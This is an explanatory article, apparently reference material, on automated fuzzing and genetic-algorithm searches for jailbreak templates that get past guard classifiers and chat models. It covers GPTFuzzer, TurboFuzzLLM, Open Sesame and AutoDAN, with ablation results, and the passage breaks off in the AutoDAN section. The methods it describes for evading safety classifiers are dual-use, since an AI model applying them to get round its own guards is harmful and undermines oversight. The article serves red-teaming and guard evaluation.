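# Evolutionary and fuzzing search over prompt templates, scored by guard classifiers

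## What is a guard classifier, and what does it mean to search against one?

A guard classifier, or guard model, is a machine-learning model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers use guard models to check the prompts that users send to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the responses those systems return. When a guard model labels text unsafe, the surrounding software usually withholds the text and shows a stock refusal.

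Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, can run a fixed set of prompts through a guard and count the errors. They can also search for errors with a program that alters prompts, records how the guard classifies them, keeps the most promising versions and alters those again. This kind of search draws on two older techniques. Fuzzing, which comes from software testing, feeds a program many altered inputs until one exposes a fault. Evolutionary algorithms improve a population of candidate solutions over many generations through variation and selection.

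### From a score to a decision

Most current guards are language models fine-tuned for this one task. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is typical. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, its input consists of an instruction, a list of unsafe content categories, the conversation, and the role to judge (user or AI). It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and follows "unsafe" with the codes of the violated categories. Developers leave out the AI's response when checking a prompt, but include the prompt for context when checking a response. They can also replace the default categories with their own.

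The one-word verdict is based on a number, the guard score. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every possible token before it emits one. According to *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the model card for an earlier version, Meta uses the probability for the first output token as the probability that the text is unsafe. The system then blocks any text that scores above a set threshold.

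Suppose a toy guard flags messages about football. It gives four football messages scores of 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.95, and four messages about other things scores of 0.02, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.55. With a threshold of 0.5, the guard blocks three of the football messages and one of the others. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches the last football message but also blocks a second message about something else. Lowering a threshold can only add to the blocked messages, and because the two groups' scores overlap, the guard can't catch every football message without also blocking some harmless ones.

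Real guards show the same trade-off. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers trained a strict and a loose classifier on different mixtures of examples and marked texts as controversial when the two disagreed. The label works like a pair of thresholds, because a controversial text counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

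Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on 79,331 texts in loose and strict modes. Switching from loose to strict raised recall, the share of unsafe texts caught, from 46.75% to 83.97%, but lowered precision, the share of flagged texts that were unsafe, from 89.12% to 68.79%. In strict mode the guard flagged nearly half of the safe texts. That figure probably overstates how often it would wrongly flag ordinary users, because most of the safe texts were borderline. They all came from one dataset, whose labels are based on scores from the Perspective API, a hosted toxicity classifier, with a cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would relabel roughly four in five of the safe texts as unsafe.

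The better setting depends on the benchmark. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an F1 score (a single figure that combines precision and recall) of 82.8 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another English prompt benchmark, it scores higher in strict mode, with 91.4 compared with 76.0 in loose mode. The difference reflects where the makers of each benchmark set the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. Qwen Team used the better mode for each benchmark when it computed its headline average, an advantage that rival guards with a single setting did not have.

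Some developers use several score ranges instead of a single cut-off. IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* treats scores up to 0.3 as safe, recommends a review for scores from 0.4 to 0.7, and advises flagging or restricting content from 0.8 upwards. *PGuard*, a 2026 paper on a new guard, takes another common approach and sets its thresholds on a separate set of examples before the test begins.

Every result of a search against a guard should be reported with the guard's false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts it flags. A guard that blocks everything is impossible to get past but useless. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for guards that handle several media, includes a similar case. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a general-purpose model used as a guard, scored 80.3 for safety but had the worst utility score of the models tested because it classed much of the benign material as harmful.

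### The open guard models of 2025 and 2026

A guard is open when anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training. Large technology companies publish most of the open guards that recur in recent evaluations. Meta's current text-and-image guard is Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters. Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard in three sizes, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and also YuFeng-XGuard. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, describes YuFeng-XGuard as a family of guards centred on reasoning.

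IBM's guard, *Granite Guardian 4.1*, lets users choose between a quick yes-or-no score and a full reasoning trace, and it accepts criteria they write themselves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also classifies text under policies the developer supplies at the time of use. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends it where explainable labels matter more than speed. NVIDIA publishes an 8-billion-parameter multilingual guard based on Meta's Llama 3.1 and a smaller guard that can reason before it answers. NVIDIA's *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b* dates the smaller model's release to November 2025. Google's ShieldGemma and the independent WildGuard, both from 2024, are still used for comparison.

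How well these guards score depends heavily on the test. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 guards and general-purpose models from 17 developers, and the best detected 93–96% of harmful content at low false-positive rates. Harsh and colleagues found recalls between 16% and 84% across 14 open guards, with Llama Guard 4 at 33% and gpt-oss-safeguard at 25%. Much of the gap is probably because the content-moderation sets in *BELLS-O* contain only clearly harmful and clearly benign texts, while Harsh and colleagues' benchmark includes many borderline ones.

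Waibl and colleagues also excluded every prompt produced by an optimisation program, because they considered such prompts specific to the system the program ran against. That rule is sensible for ranking guards on equal terms, but it means the ranking provides little information about how well a guard performs against a search that adapts to it.

### Templates, queries and success rates

The target is the system under test, which can be a guard model, a language model, or both together. Each call to the target is one query. Calls to other models, such as one that rewords prompts, also take time and money, but they should be counted separately because a service provider can see and limit only the calls to its own system.

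Many searches work on templates instead of single prompts. A template is reusable text with a slot for different requests, as in "Explain ___ to a ten-year-old", where the slot might hold "photosynthesis" or "compound interest". A search can try the same template on many requests at once. A seed is a prompt or template that a search starts from or picks to change next.

A judge, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model, decides whether each test prompt succeeded. The attack success rate is the share of test requests for which the judge found at least one successful prompt within the query budget. For example, suppose a search makes 20 queries for each of 50 requests, or 1,000 in all. If 45 prompts succeed and they cover 30 of the requests, the attack success rate is 60%, even though only 4.5% of the prompts worked. A larger budget can raise the rate without any change in the method,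 so the rate means little unless the budget is reported with it.

### Three levels of access

A search's options depend on what it can observe. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation of twelve published defences, distinguishes three levels of access.

Anyone who downloads an open guard has full access to it. With the model's weights, a tester can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would move the score. Gradients are less helpful for text than for images because text changes in whole tokens, not in small steps. GCG, a well-known gradient method, takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to optimise a 20-token suffix. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

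At the middle level, the tester sees the guard's scores but not its weights. This is enough for an evolutionary search, which only needs a number to rank its candidates by, called the fitness. If rewording a message about football lowers the toy guard's score from 0.80 to 0.70, the guard still blocks the message, but the search can keep the new wording and vary it further.

At the lowest level, the tester sees only labels. Both versions of the message come back as "blocked", so the tester can't tell from the answer which came closer to passing. The search must rank its candidates by some other number, such as how many different requests a template has carried past the guard so far, or the score of a different classifier. Companies that host their own guards decide which of the two lower levels outsiders get.

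### Three jobs for a classifier

A classifier can do three different jobs in a search, and papers with similar titles often give it different ones.

In some studies the guard is the target, and the search looks for unsafe text with a low guard score. Nasr and colleagues did this with four detectors of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will process, such as an e-mail. After each attempt, the search received the detector's confidence score and its decision. An attempt succeeded only if it got past the detector and the language model behind it carried out the hidden instruction. The search succeeded in most cases against all four detectors. ZJU-Safety, a group that released the open guard DARWIN-Guard in 2026, similarly uses an evolving search during training to find prompts that the current guard misses and turn them into new training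 examples.

In other studies, the target is a language model and the guard scores its responses. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write test prompts for language models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and uses Llama-Guard-3-8B to score the responses. This reverses the direction of the search, which now favours high guard scores because they indicate unsafe responses. If the guard mistakenly flags a harmless response, the search records a false success. The study also takes its risk categories from Llama Guard 3, so its results have no separate category for a kind of harm that is missing from the guard's list.

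A classifier outside the system under test can also supply the fitness score. A tester might use a hosted moderation service this way when the real target returns only labels. A good score from the service would be only a prediction about the target, so the tester would have to confirm it by querying the target. There seems to be no clear published example in which the scoring classifier is entirely outside the target. The nearest case is Model Armor, a proprietary Google product and one of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. Its score guided the search, but it was also part of the target.

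Two papers can therefore both report a 90% success rate using Llama Guard but measure different things. If Llama Guard was the target, 90% of the requests got past it, perhaps without any language model answering them. If it was the judge, a language model answered 90% of the requests with responses that Llama Guard labeled unsafe, and the figure doesn't measure how easily Llama Guard itself can be fooled.

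### The loop that the methods share

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as the same four-step loop: propose, score, select and update. A search against the toy football guard, which has a threshold of 0.5, might start from a message that scores 0.80.

1. Propose: the program makes three reworded versions of the message.
2. Score: the guard returns 0.85, 0.70 and 0.45.
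3. Select: the program keeps the versions with 0.70 and 0.45.
4. Update: these two replace the original in the pool, and the next round starts from them.

The version that scores 0.45 is already below the threshold, but a message about gardening would score low too. The search has found an error in the guard only if the message is still about football, so the judge has to check that before the version counts as a success.

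The methods carry out the steps differently. A simple fuzzer picks a seed and applies a mutation, which changes one existing candidate. A genetic algorithm usually adds crossover, which combines parts of two or more candidates. Quality-diversity search changes the selection step by keeping an archive of the best candidate of each kind, while the other methods mostly keep the best overall. People can follow the same steps too. Nasr and colleagues organised a competition with more than 500 participants, who wrote a text, submitted it, watched what the system did and revised their best attempt.

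An evaluation is adaptive when testers adjust the loop to the defence they are testing. Nasr and colleagues do not consider a defence robust if any adaptive version of the loop defeats it. A search that finds nothing does not prove a defence robust, since the search may have been poor.

In attacker-model rewriting, a language model uses feedback on its last prompt to write a better one. PAIR and TAP are the best-known examples. A population search keeps many candidates at once, produces new ones by mutation and crossover, and selects which to keep by their fitness. The two methods can overlap in practice. The search that Nasr and colleagues ran against the four detectors kept a database of promising candidates, as an evolutionary algorithm does, and used a language model to write the mutations based on feedback on earlier attempts.

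## How does a fuzzer search through prompt templates?

The hard part of fuzzing is deciding which altered inputs to keep and alter again. Software fuzzers decide this using crashes and records of which code ran, but a language model provides neither.

### From random characters to code coverage

Fuzzing began after a researcher logged in to his workstation from home on a rainy night, and noise on the telephone line added stray characters to his commands, some of which crashed standard programs. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested this deliberately. They wrote a program called fuzz, which generates random characters, and fed its output to 88 common UNIX programs. On each of the six systems they tested fully, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the programs crashed or hung. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the team ran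 the tests in 1988 and published them in 1990.

The test took little work because a program failed only if it crashed or ran forever. The researchers did not check whether the output of a program that ended normally was correct. A script could therefore classify every run by looking for the file that UNIX leaves behind after a crash.

Unlike purely random testing, AFL, a fuzzer that Michal Zalewski wrote at Google, uses the results of earlier runs to decide which inputs to build on. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing with AFL++* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, dates AFL's first release to November 2013. A tester first compiles the program with extra instructions that record every jump from one block of code to another. AFL then takes an input file from a queue, changes it (for example, by flipping bits, adding small numbers or splicing in part of another file) and runs the program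 on the result. If the run contains a jump that no earlier run made, AFL adds the new file to the queue. Otherwise, it usually discards the file.

Suppose one run passes through blocks A, B, C, D and E in order, and a second passes through A, B, C, A and E. The second run contains two new jumps, from C to A and from A to E, so AFL keeps its input. A third run that only repeats known jumps in a different order would not count as new. However, AFL also keeps inputs that make a known jump occur many more times than before.

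This feedback makes a large difference. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of AFL hosted by its successor project, reports a test on GNU patch, a small file-editing utility. The starting file exercised 163 jumps. Over a comparable number of runs, blind mutation reached 265 and AFL reached 2,597. AFL's queue also mattered, because it adds new finds without automatically replacing older ones. Fuzzers that kept a single file and tried to improve it did little better than blind mutation.

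### What replaces crashes and coverage

In *LLM-Fuzzer*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a judge's verdict on each response to guide their fuzzer, which they acknowledge has no signal from crashes or code coverage. A language model does not crash when it gives a harmful answer. It also performs much the same calculations for every prompt, so a record of which code ran would hardly distinguish a refusal from a harmful response.

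AFL uses new coverage to detect progress before any fault appears, and crashes to detect the faults themselves. In prompt fuzzing, the judge has to do both jobs. A yes-or-no verdict detects only the fault, so a near miss looks the same as a useless prompt, as it does with a guard that returns only labels. The verdict also doesn't measure novelty, so a prompt that succeeds in the same way as its parent counts as a full success, whereas AFL would discard an input that repeated its parent's path. Verdicts can also be wrong, which is rarely a problem with crashes.

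Access to a guard model's scores would restore some of the lost information, but fuzzers that target a language model can rely only on the judge.

Prompt fuzzers also need a different way to mutate their inputs, so they ask a second language model to make the changes. Flipping bits often leaves an image file that a program can still open, but it turns a sentence into gibberish.

### The parts of GPTFuzzer

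*GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for later template fuzzers. Its fuzzer targeted chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B-Chat and used only their responses. Each round, it selects a template from a pool, mutates it, inserts a request into the slot and sends the prompt to the target. If the judge classifies the response as a success, the new template joins the pool. The search continues until it uses up its query budget or meets another stopping condition.

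The pool began with 77 templates that people had written and shared online. Yu and colleagues chose templates whose slot would take any request, and left out those that needed reworking by hand for each request. They condensed templates that needed several messages into a single message, so that each test would take one query.

GPTFuzzer has five kinds of mutation. The examples below apply them to the harmless template "Explain ___ to a ten-year-old".

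| Mutation | What it does | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Writes a template in a similar style with different content | Describe ___ to a visitor from the year 1800 |
| Crossover | Merges two templates | Explain ___ to a ten-year-old in the form of a recipe |
| Expand | Adds material at the beginning | It is a wet afternoon at school. Explain ___ to a ten-year-old |
| Shorten | Condenses the text | Explain ___ simply |
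| Rephrase | Changes the wording but keeps the meaning | How would you explain ___ to a child of ten? |

ChatGPT carried out all five mutation operations. It samples its words at random, so it can turn the same seed into several different mutants. Expand adds text only at the beginning of the seed because ChatGPT could not reliably insert it anywhere else. When the researchers rated insertion attempts from 0 to 3, ChatGPT averaged 0.23 and GPT-4 averaged 1.96. They still preferred ChatGPT because it was almost as good as GPT-4 at the five operations they used and took about a third of the time.

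The judge was RoBERTa, a small language model that the team trained for the purpose. They combined the 77 templates with 100 requests and labelled ChatGPT's 7,700 responses by hand. A response counted as a success if it contained the forbidden content, even if it also included a warning. A response that adopted the template's role but withheld the content counted as a refusal.

On responses to requests absent from its training data, the judge, a RoBERTa model, caught 94.1% of the successes and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the refusals. GPT-4 caught 92.5% but wrongly flagged 8.2%, and it took 87 minutes to do what the judge did in 37 seconds. OpenAI's moderation service, a general-purpose guard, caught only 12.7%. One possible reason is that a harmful plan need not contain any toxic words. A step such as assembling a skilled team looks innocent to a classifier that isn't given the user's request.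 All these figures come from ChatGPT's responses to the original templates, so the judge's accuracy may have been different on other models and on the templates that the search later created.

GPTFuzzer keeps a mutated template if it produces at least one successful response, whether the search covers one request or 100. In a search over 100 requests, it tries each new template on all of them and uses the share of successes as the template's score. A template that works for only one of the 100 therefore stays in the pool. Because this threshold is low, the search relies mostly on the selection step to favour good templates.

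### Choosing the next seed

A search that always mutated its best template would miss others that might lead further. A search that chose at random would waste queries on poor ones. Many software fuzzers balance the two with a rule called the upper confidence bound, or UCB. It gives each seed the following score and picks the highest:

score = r + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the average reward the seed has earned so far, N is the total number of rounds, n is the number of times the search has chosen this seed, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term. The first term favours seeds that have earned high rewards, and the second adds a bonus for seeds the search has rarely tried.

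Suppose c = 0.5 and N = 20. One seed has an average reward of 0.6, and the search has chosen it 9 times. Its bonus is 0.5 × √(5.99 / 10), or about 0.39, so its score is about 0.99. Another seed has an average reward of 0.3, and the search has chosen it once. Its bonus is 0.5 × √(5.99 / 2), or about 0.87, so its score is about 1.17 and the search chooses it next.

If that second attempt gets no reward, the seed's average falls to 0.15 and its score to about 0.86. The first seed, still at about 0.99, now has the higher score. The fuzzer has used only one round to retry the weaker seed.

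The rule can still get stuck on one family of templates, because n counts how often a seed has been chosen but not how often its descendants have. Suppose the seed with the 0.6 average produces a successful mutant. The mutant enters the pool with n = 0, and its bonus alone is about 1.22, higher than the full score of either older seed. If the search picks it and it also produces a successful mutant, that mutant enters with n = 0 too. A family that succeeds early therefore keeps adding seeds with large bonuses, while families without a success add none. When Yu and colleagues drew the family tree of a search that used UCB, it was extremely lopsided.

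Their alternative, MCTS-Explore, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method for finding promising branches in a large tree of options. The 77 original templates are the first branches, and each mutant branches from the template it came from. To choose a seed, the program starts at the root and moves to the branch with the best score, using the same formula with the parent's visits in place of N. It repeats this until it reaches a template with no mutants. After the test, it updates the average reward and the number of visits for every template along the path. An original template therefore accumulates the visits of all its descendants, and its bonus shrinks as those visits add up.

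Ordinary tree search always continues to the end of a branch, so a good template would never be mutated again once it had produced a successful one. MCTS-Explore instead stops early with a set probability at each step, which gives older templates another turn. Ordinary tree search can also still concentrate on one family of templates if the rewards there are high enough. To counter this, MCTS-Explore subtracts a penalty proportional to the path's length from each reward, but keeps the reward for a success at or above a minimum.

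For instance, with a penalty of 0.15 per step and a minimum of 0.1, a success worth 1 counts as 0.55 on a path of three steps. On a path of eight steps, subtracting the penalty would give −0.2, so the program records 0.1. Successes on long paths still count, but less than those on short ones.

### Which parts of GPTFuzzer matter?

Yu and colleagues tested the parts with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They ran each version against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 requests with a budget of 50,000 queries. Each template used 100 queries, so each search could try about 500 templates. The table shows the share of requests for which the best template succeeded, and the share for which at least one of the best five did.

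| Version | Best template | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written templates, no search | 20% | 47% |
| Full GPTFuzzer (MCTS-Explore, all mutations) | 60% | 87% |
| Random selection | 37% | 55% |
| Selection in rotation | 29% | 59% |
| UCB selection | 55% | 81% |
| Crossover only | 47% | 72% |
| Expand only | 39% | 65% |
| Generate only | 37% | 55% |
| Rephrase only | 32% | 59% |
| Shorten only | 23% | 49% |

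Selecting templates by reward clearly helped. Both UCB and MCTS-Explore beat random choice and simple rotation by more than 20 points for the best five templates. The advantage of MCTS-Explore over UCB is much less certain, because the difference is five or six requests out of 100 and each version has only one reported result.

A related experiment in the same paper suggests that gaps of this size can arise by chance. When the search started with templates that had each worked at least once against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the best template it produced had a 47% success rate, compared with 53% when it started with templates that had never worked. It's hard to see why starting with templates that had never worked would be better, so a six-point difference is probably within the normal variation between runs.

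Using all the mutations together worked better than using any one alone. Of the single mutations, crossover did best, followed by expansion, while shortening barely improved on the human-written templates. Crossover and expansion each produced about a quarter of the templates across all the experiments. Both tend to make templates longer, and the researchers suggest that the target models may be more vulnerable to long templates, though they did not test this separately.

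Seed quality mattered more when the search worked on one request at a time with a limit of 500 queries. On 46 of the requests, all 77 original templates had failed. GPTFuzzer succeeded on all 46 when it started from the five best templates, but on only 21 when it started from the templates that had never worked.

The 25 failed requests in that last test also provide a check on the judge. Each used 500 queries, and the judge flagged none of the 12,500 responses. If it had wrongly flagged 2.7% of them, as it did in its validation test, almost no request would have gone 500 queries without a positive verdict. Its false positive rate on Llama-2's refusals must therefore have been much lower.

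The search can also produce templates that work on new models and requests. In another experiment, GPTFuzzer scored each template on three models at once and kept it only if it succeeded on all three. It then tested the five best templates with 100 new requests on models that the search had never queried. At least one of the five succeeded on over 90% of the requests with Claude 2 and over 60% with GPT-4. Those models are now several generations old, so the rates don't describe current models, but the experiment shows why testers search for templates instead of single prompts.

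### TurboFuzzLLM's changes

*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports three problems that a team at Amazon Web Services found when they tried to use GPTFuzzer in practice. The range of mutations was too narrow. New templates often succeeded on the same easy requests and failed on the hard ones. GPTFuzzer also tried every template on every request, even when the template was plainly failing.

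TurboFuzzLLM keeps the basic loop and adds five mutations. Two insert fixed text, one to set conditions on the reply that rule out the usual forms of refusal and the other to steer how the reply begins. The other three use a language model. The first of these adds new material at the end of a template. The second, called transfer mutation, shows the model an original template next to one of its most successful descendants and asks it to make the same change to a different template, so one step can reproduce the effect of several earlier mutations. The third gives the model three successful templates from the same family as examples.

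The program also learns which mutation to use. GPTFuzzer picks one at random, while TurboFuzzLLM keeps a table with a value for each pairing of an original template and a mutation. Most of the time it chooses mutations in proportion to these values, and the rest of the time it chooses at random to keep exploring. After each test, it updates the value with a formula from Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards:

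new value = (1 − α) · old value + α · (reward + γ · best value in the row)

The reward is the mutant's success rate. The learning rate α sets how far the value moves towards the latest result, and γ sets how much weight the best available mutation gets. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0, a reward of 0.6 raises a value of 0.2 to 0.4. A similar table without the pairings replaces MCTS-Explore for choosing templates.

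Two further changes save queries. The program first tries the original templates unchanged, to deal with the easy requests and fill in the tables. It also abandons a template after consecutive failures on a tenth of the requests in the list. This could discard a template that would have worked on a later request, so the program also has the option of retesting a template unchanged.

### Which changes helped?

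Goel and colleagues ran their ablations against GPT-4o with a budget of 4,000 queries and 200 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. They gave GPTFuzzer the same judge and mutation-writing model as their own program, along with several of their engineering improvements. One of these removes a request from the list as soon as any template succeeds on it, so both programs spend their remaining queries on unsolved requests.

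| Version | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Full TurboFuzzLLM | 98% |
| Without early exit | 31% |
| Without the first pass over the original templates | 93% |
| Without either of these | 42% |
| Without the new mutations | 54% |
| With MCTS-Explore choosing the templates | 72% |
| With random choice of mutations | 75% |
| With both older selection methods | 76% |
| GPTFuzzer | 28% |

The early exit had the largest effect, mostly because it saves queries on useless templates. At the start of a run, trying a useless template on every request uses 200 queries, so 20 of them would exhaust the budget. With the early exit, each uses 20 queries, so the same budget covers 200 of them. The benefit should be smaller when queries are plentiful. GPTFuzzer itself reached 69% with five times the budget.

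The new mutations came second, and two of them accounted for most of their effect. Removing transfer mutation cut the success rate to 61%, and removing the conditions on the reply cut it to 69%. The fixed opening for the reply had a moderate effect, and the success rate was 83% without it. Removing either of the other two changed the success rate by five points or fewer.

The learned selection methods helped less, and their separate contributions are hard to tell apart, since replacing both reduced performance no more than replacing either one. Removing both query-saving steps also did less damage than removing the early exit alone, probably because the first pass uses many queries without the early exit, as the program then tries every original template on the full list of unsolved requests. The parts clearly depend on one another, because the losses from removing the query-saving steps,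 the new mutations and the new selection methods add up to 122 points, while the whole gap between the two programs is only 70.

Both programs change only the template and insert the request word for word. Yu and colleagues list this as a weakness of GPTFuzzer, since a filter could look for keywords in the request and reject the prompt. A guard model that reads the prompt could also detect the request, and neither paper tested its fuzzer against a named guard. Their success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well template fuzzing works against guards.

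## How does a genetic algorithm evolve text, and what does crossover add?

A template fuzzer tests one new template at a time and adds the successful ones to a growing pool, while a genetic algorithm works on a group of candidates at once and replaces most of them every round.

### The parts of a genetic algorithm

The group is called the population, and each round produces a new generation. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a round as three steps: select parents, vary them, and decide which candidates go on to the next generation.

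The algorithm selects parents by fitness. Under one common rule, a candidate's chance of selection is proportional to its fitness. Another rule, tournament selection, draws two candidates at random and picks the fitter one. Both rules favour fitter candidates but give weaker ones some chance, because a weak candidate may contain a useful part.

Parents produce new candidates through crossover and mutation. Many algorithms also use elitism, which copies the best candidates into the next generation unchanged so that the best score can't fall.

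Suppose the task is to write a formal note that thanks some colleagues and asks for a report. A toy classifier scores formality by adding up word weights: "appreciate" +4, "assistance" +2, "submit" +2, "please" +1, "thanks" −1, "cheers" −2 and "gimme" −3. All other words count as zero. The population has four notes, each with two sentences.

| Generation | Note | Origin | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
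| 0 | A: We appreciate your help. Send the report. | Start | 4 |
| 0 | B: Thanks for your help. Please submit the report. | Start | 2 |
| 0 | C: Thanks for your assistance. Send the report. | Start | 1 |
| 0 | D: Cheers for your help. Gimme the report. | Start | −5 |
| 1 | A: We appreciate your help. Send the report. | Elitism | 4 |
| 1 | E: We appreciate your help. Please submit the report. | Crossover of A and B | 7 |
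| 1 | F: Thanks for your help. Send the report. | Crossover of B and A | −1 |
| 1 | G: Thanks for your assistance. Submit the report. | Mutation of C | 3 |
| 2 | E: We appreciate your help. Please submit the report. | Elitism | 7 |
| 2 | H: We appreciate your help. Submit the report. | Crossover of E and G | 6 |
| 2 | I: Thanks for your assistance. Please submit the report. | Crossover of G and E | 4 |
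| 2 | J: We appreciate your assistance. Please submit the report. | Mutation of E | 9 |

To make generation 1, the program keeps A, the best note. It then holds two tournaments, in which A beats D and B beats C. The winners swap their second sentences to produce E and F. In a third tournament C beats D, and mutation replaces "send" with "submit" in C to make G.

Generation 2 follows the same steps. E survives, E and G swap second sentences, and mutation replaces "help" with "assistance" in another copy of E. The average fitness has risen from 0.5 to 3.25 to 6.5 after only ten classifier calls. Both crossover children in generation 2 scored lower than E, so if the mutation had also failed, only elitism would have kept the best score at 7.

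The classifier scores a note without checking its meaning, so "We appreciate your assistance" written twice would score 12 even though the request for the report is gone. Crossover can't produce that note here because it always joins a first sentence to a second one. Real searches need similar rules, or a judge that checks the result's meaning.

### When crossover helps and when it breaks text

Crossover works well on the notes because the two sentences contribute to the score independently. A second sentence worth 3 points adds 3 points to any note, so a good sentence from one parent keeps its value when combined with a good sentence from another.

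Mutation alone could also have turned A into E by replacing "send" with "submit" and adding "please", since each change raises the score on its own. Crossover would matter more if neither change helped without the other. Mutation would then have to make both changes before the score rose, while crossover could bring in the whole sentence at once.

Text often doesn't divide so neatly, because a word that works in one sentence can change the meaning of another. Swapping the last words of two favourable comments, "The film was not bad" and "The film was very good", produces the children "The film was not good" and "The film was very bad", both unfavourable. Longer texts have the same problem when a pronoun or a "therefore" refers to a sentence that crossover has removed.

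Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *EvoPrompt*, point out that standard evolutionary operators usually change the parts of a candidate independently and ignore the connections between them. Text searches have mainly dealt with this by keeping the parents closely aligned, cutting only between sentences, or asking a language model to combine the parents.

### Early attacks on text classifiers

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) took the first approach in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. Their algorithm replaced words in film reviews until a classifier mistook a positive review for a negative one, or the reverse. Mutation picked a word at random and listed its near-synonyms. A language model removed those that didn't fit the context, and the algorithm chose the remaining one that most raised the classifier's probability for the wrong label, which was also the fitness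 score.

Every candidate was a version of the same review, with synonyms in the same positions. Crossover could therefore build a child by taking each word at random from either parent, with little risk of scrambling the sentence.

The algorithm succeeded on 97% of the reviews and changed an average of 14.7% of their words. A simpler program that repeated the mutation without a population succeeded on 52% and changed 19%. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment, so the changes mostly preserved the meaning. The simpler program lacked both crossover and selection, so the comparison shows that the population helped but not how much crossover contributed.

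This method needs the classifier's confidence scores. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) deals with classifiers that return only labels. Its program first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes. It then restores original words for as long as the label stays wrong, using similarity to the original text to decide the order. The genetic algorithm starts from the resulting misclassified text.

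Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, later tested whether a genetic algorithm's results justified the number of queries it needed. Earlier studies had often introduced a new algorithm along with new rules for which words could be changed, so a higher success rate might have come from looser rules. Yoo and colleagues tested several algorithms under the same rules. The table shows some of their results for BERT, a small language model trained here as a sentiment classifier, on long Yelp reviews and shorter film reviews. Query counts are averages per successful attack.

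| Method | Success, Yelp | Queries, Yelp | Success, films | Queries, films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, most important words first | 33.2% | 187 | 17.8% | 28 |
| Greedy, all words | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam search | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

A greedy search repeatedly makes the single best change. Beam search instead keeps several of the best texts at each step, here eight. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and rules, the genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one. Particle swarm optimisation, another population method, crosses each candidate with the best version found so far. It often had the highest success rate, but on average it beat beam search by only 1.2% while using about six times as many queries.

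One likely reason is that the task suited simple methods. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the benefit of each further word change may shrink in a regular way, and greedy search does well when this happens. If word changes contribute almost independently, crossover can combine them safely, but greedy search can also find them one at a time.

Yoo and colleagues also required crossover children to follow the same rules as all other candidates, a requirement the 2018 algorithm lacked. If a child broke a rule, the program tried up to 20 more times and then used one of the parents instead. Even closely aligned texts could evidently produce children that broke the rules, and allowing such children may account for part of the 2018 algorithm's success.

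### Open Sesame

*Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (Lapid, Langberg and Sipper, 2023) applied a genetic algorithm to chat models. Each candidate was a string of 20, 40 or 60 tokens added to the end of a request, and the first generation was random. The program chose parents by tournament selection. Crossover cut two parents at a random point and swapped their ends, which could not break the grammar because the strings were already gibberish. Mutation replaced random tokens, and the best fifth of the population carried over to the next generation.

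To compute fitness, the program converted each of the target's replies into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and measured its similarity to the embedding of a fixed, agreeable opening. This gave the search a graded signal without access to the model's internals.

The search tested each candidate on 50 requests in every generation, so a population of 10 took 50,000 queries over 100 generations, and a population of 30 took 150,000.

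The average success rates were between 94% and 99% on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the test for success was weak. A reply passed if it started with the set phrase and contained none of a few stock refusals. The researchers had also told the models to use that phrase whenever they knew the answer. In one published example, the reply to a dangerous request begins agreeably but turns into advice on pest control. The figures mainly show that the search could change how replies began.

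Lapid and colleagues note that another language model could probably detect the strings because they make no sense. Their study doesn't test a version without crossover, so crossover's contribution is unknown.

### AutoDAN's two levels

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program designed to produce readable prompts. The program starts from a well-known human-written prompt and uses a language model to write variations of it for the first generation.

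Its fitness is also based on an agreeable opening to the reply, but it measures the probability that the target would produce that opening. The program multiplies the probabilities of the opening's tokens, each calculated after the prompt and the tokens before it, and takes the logarithm:

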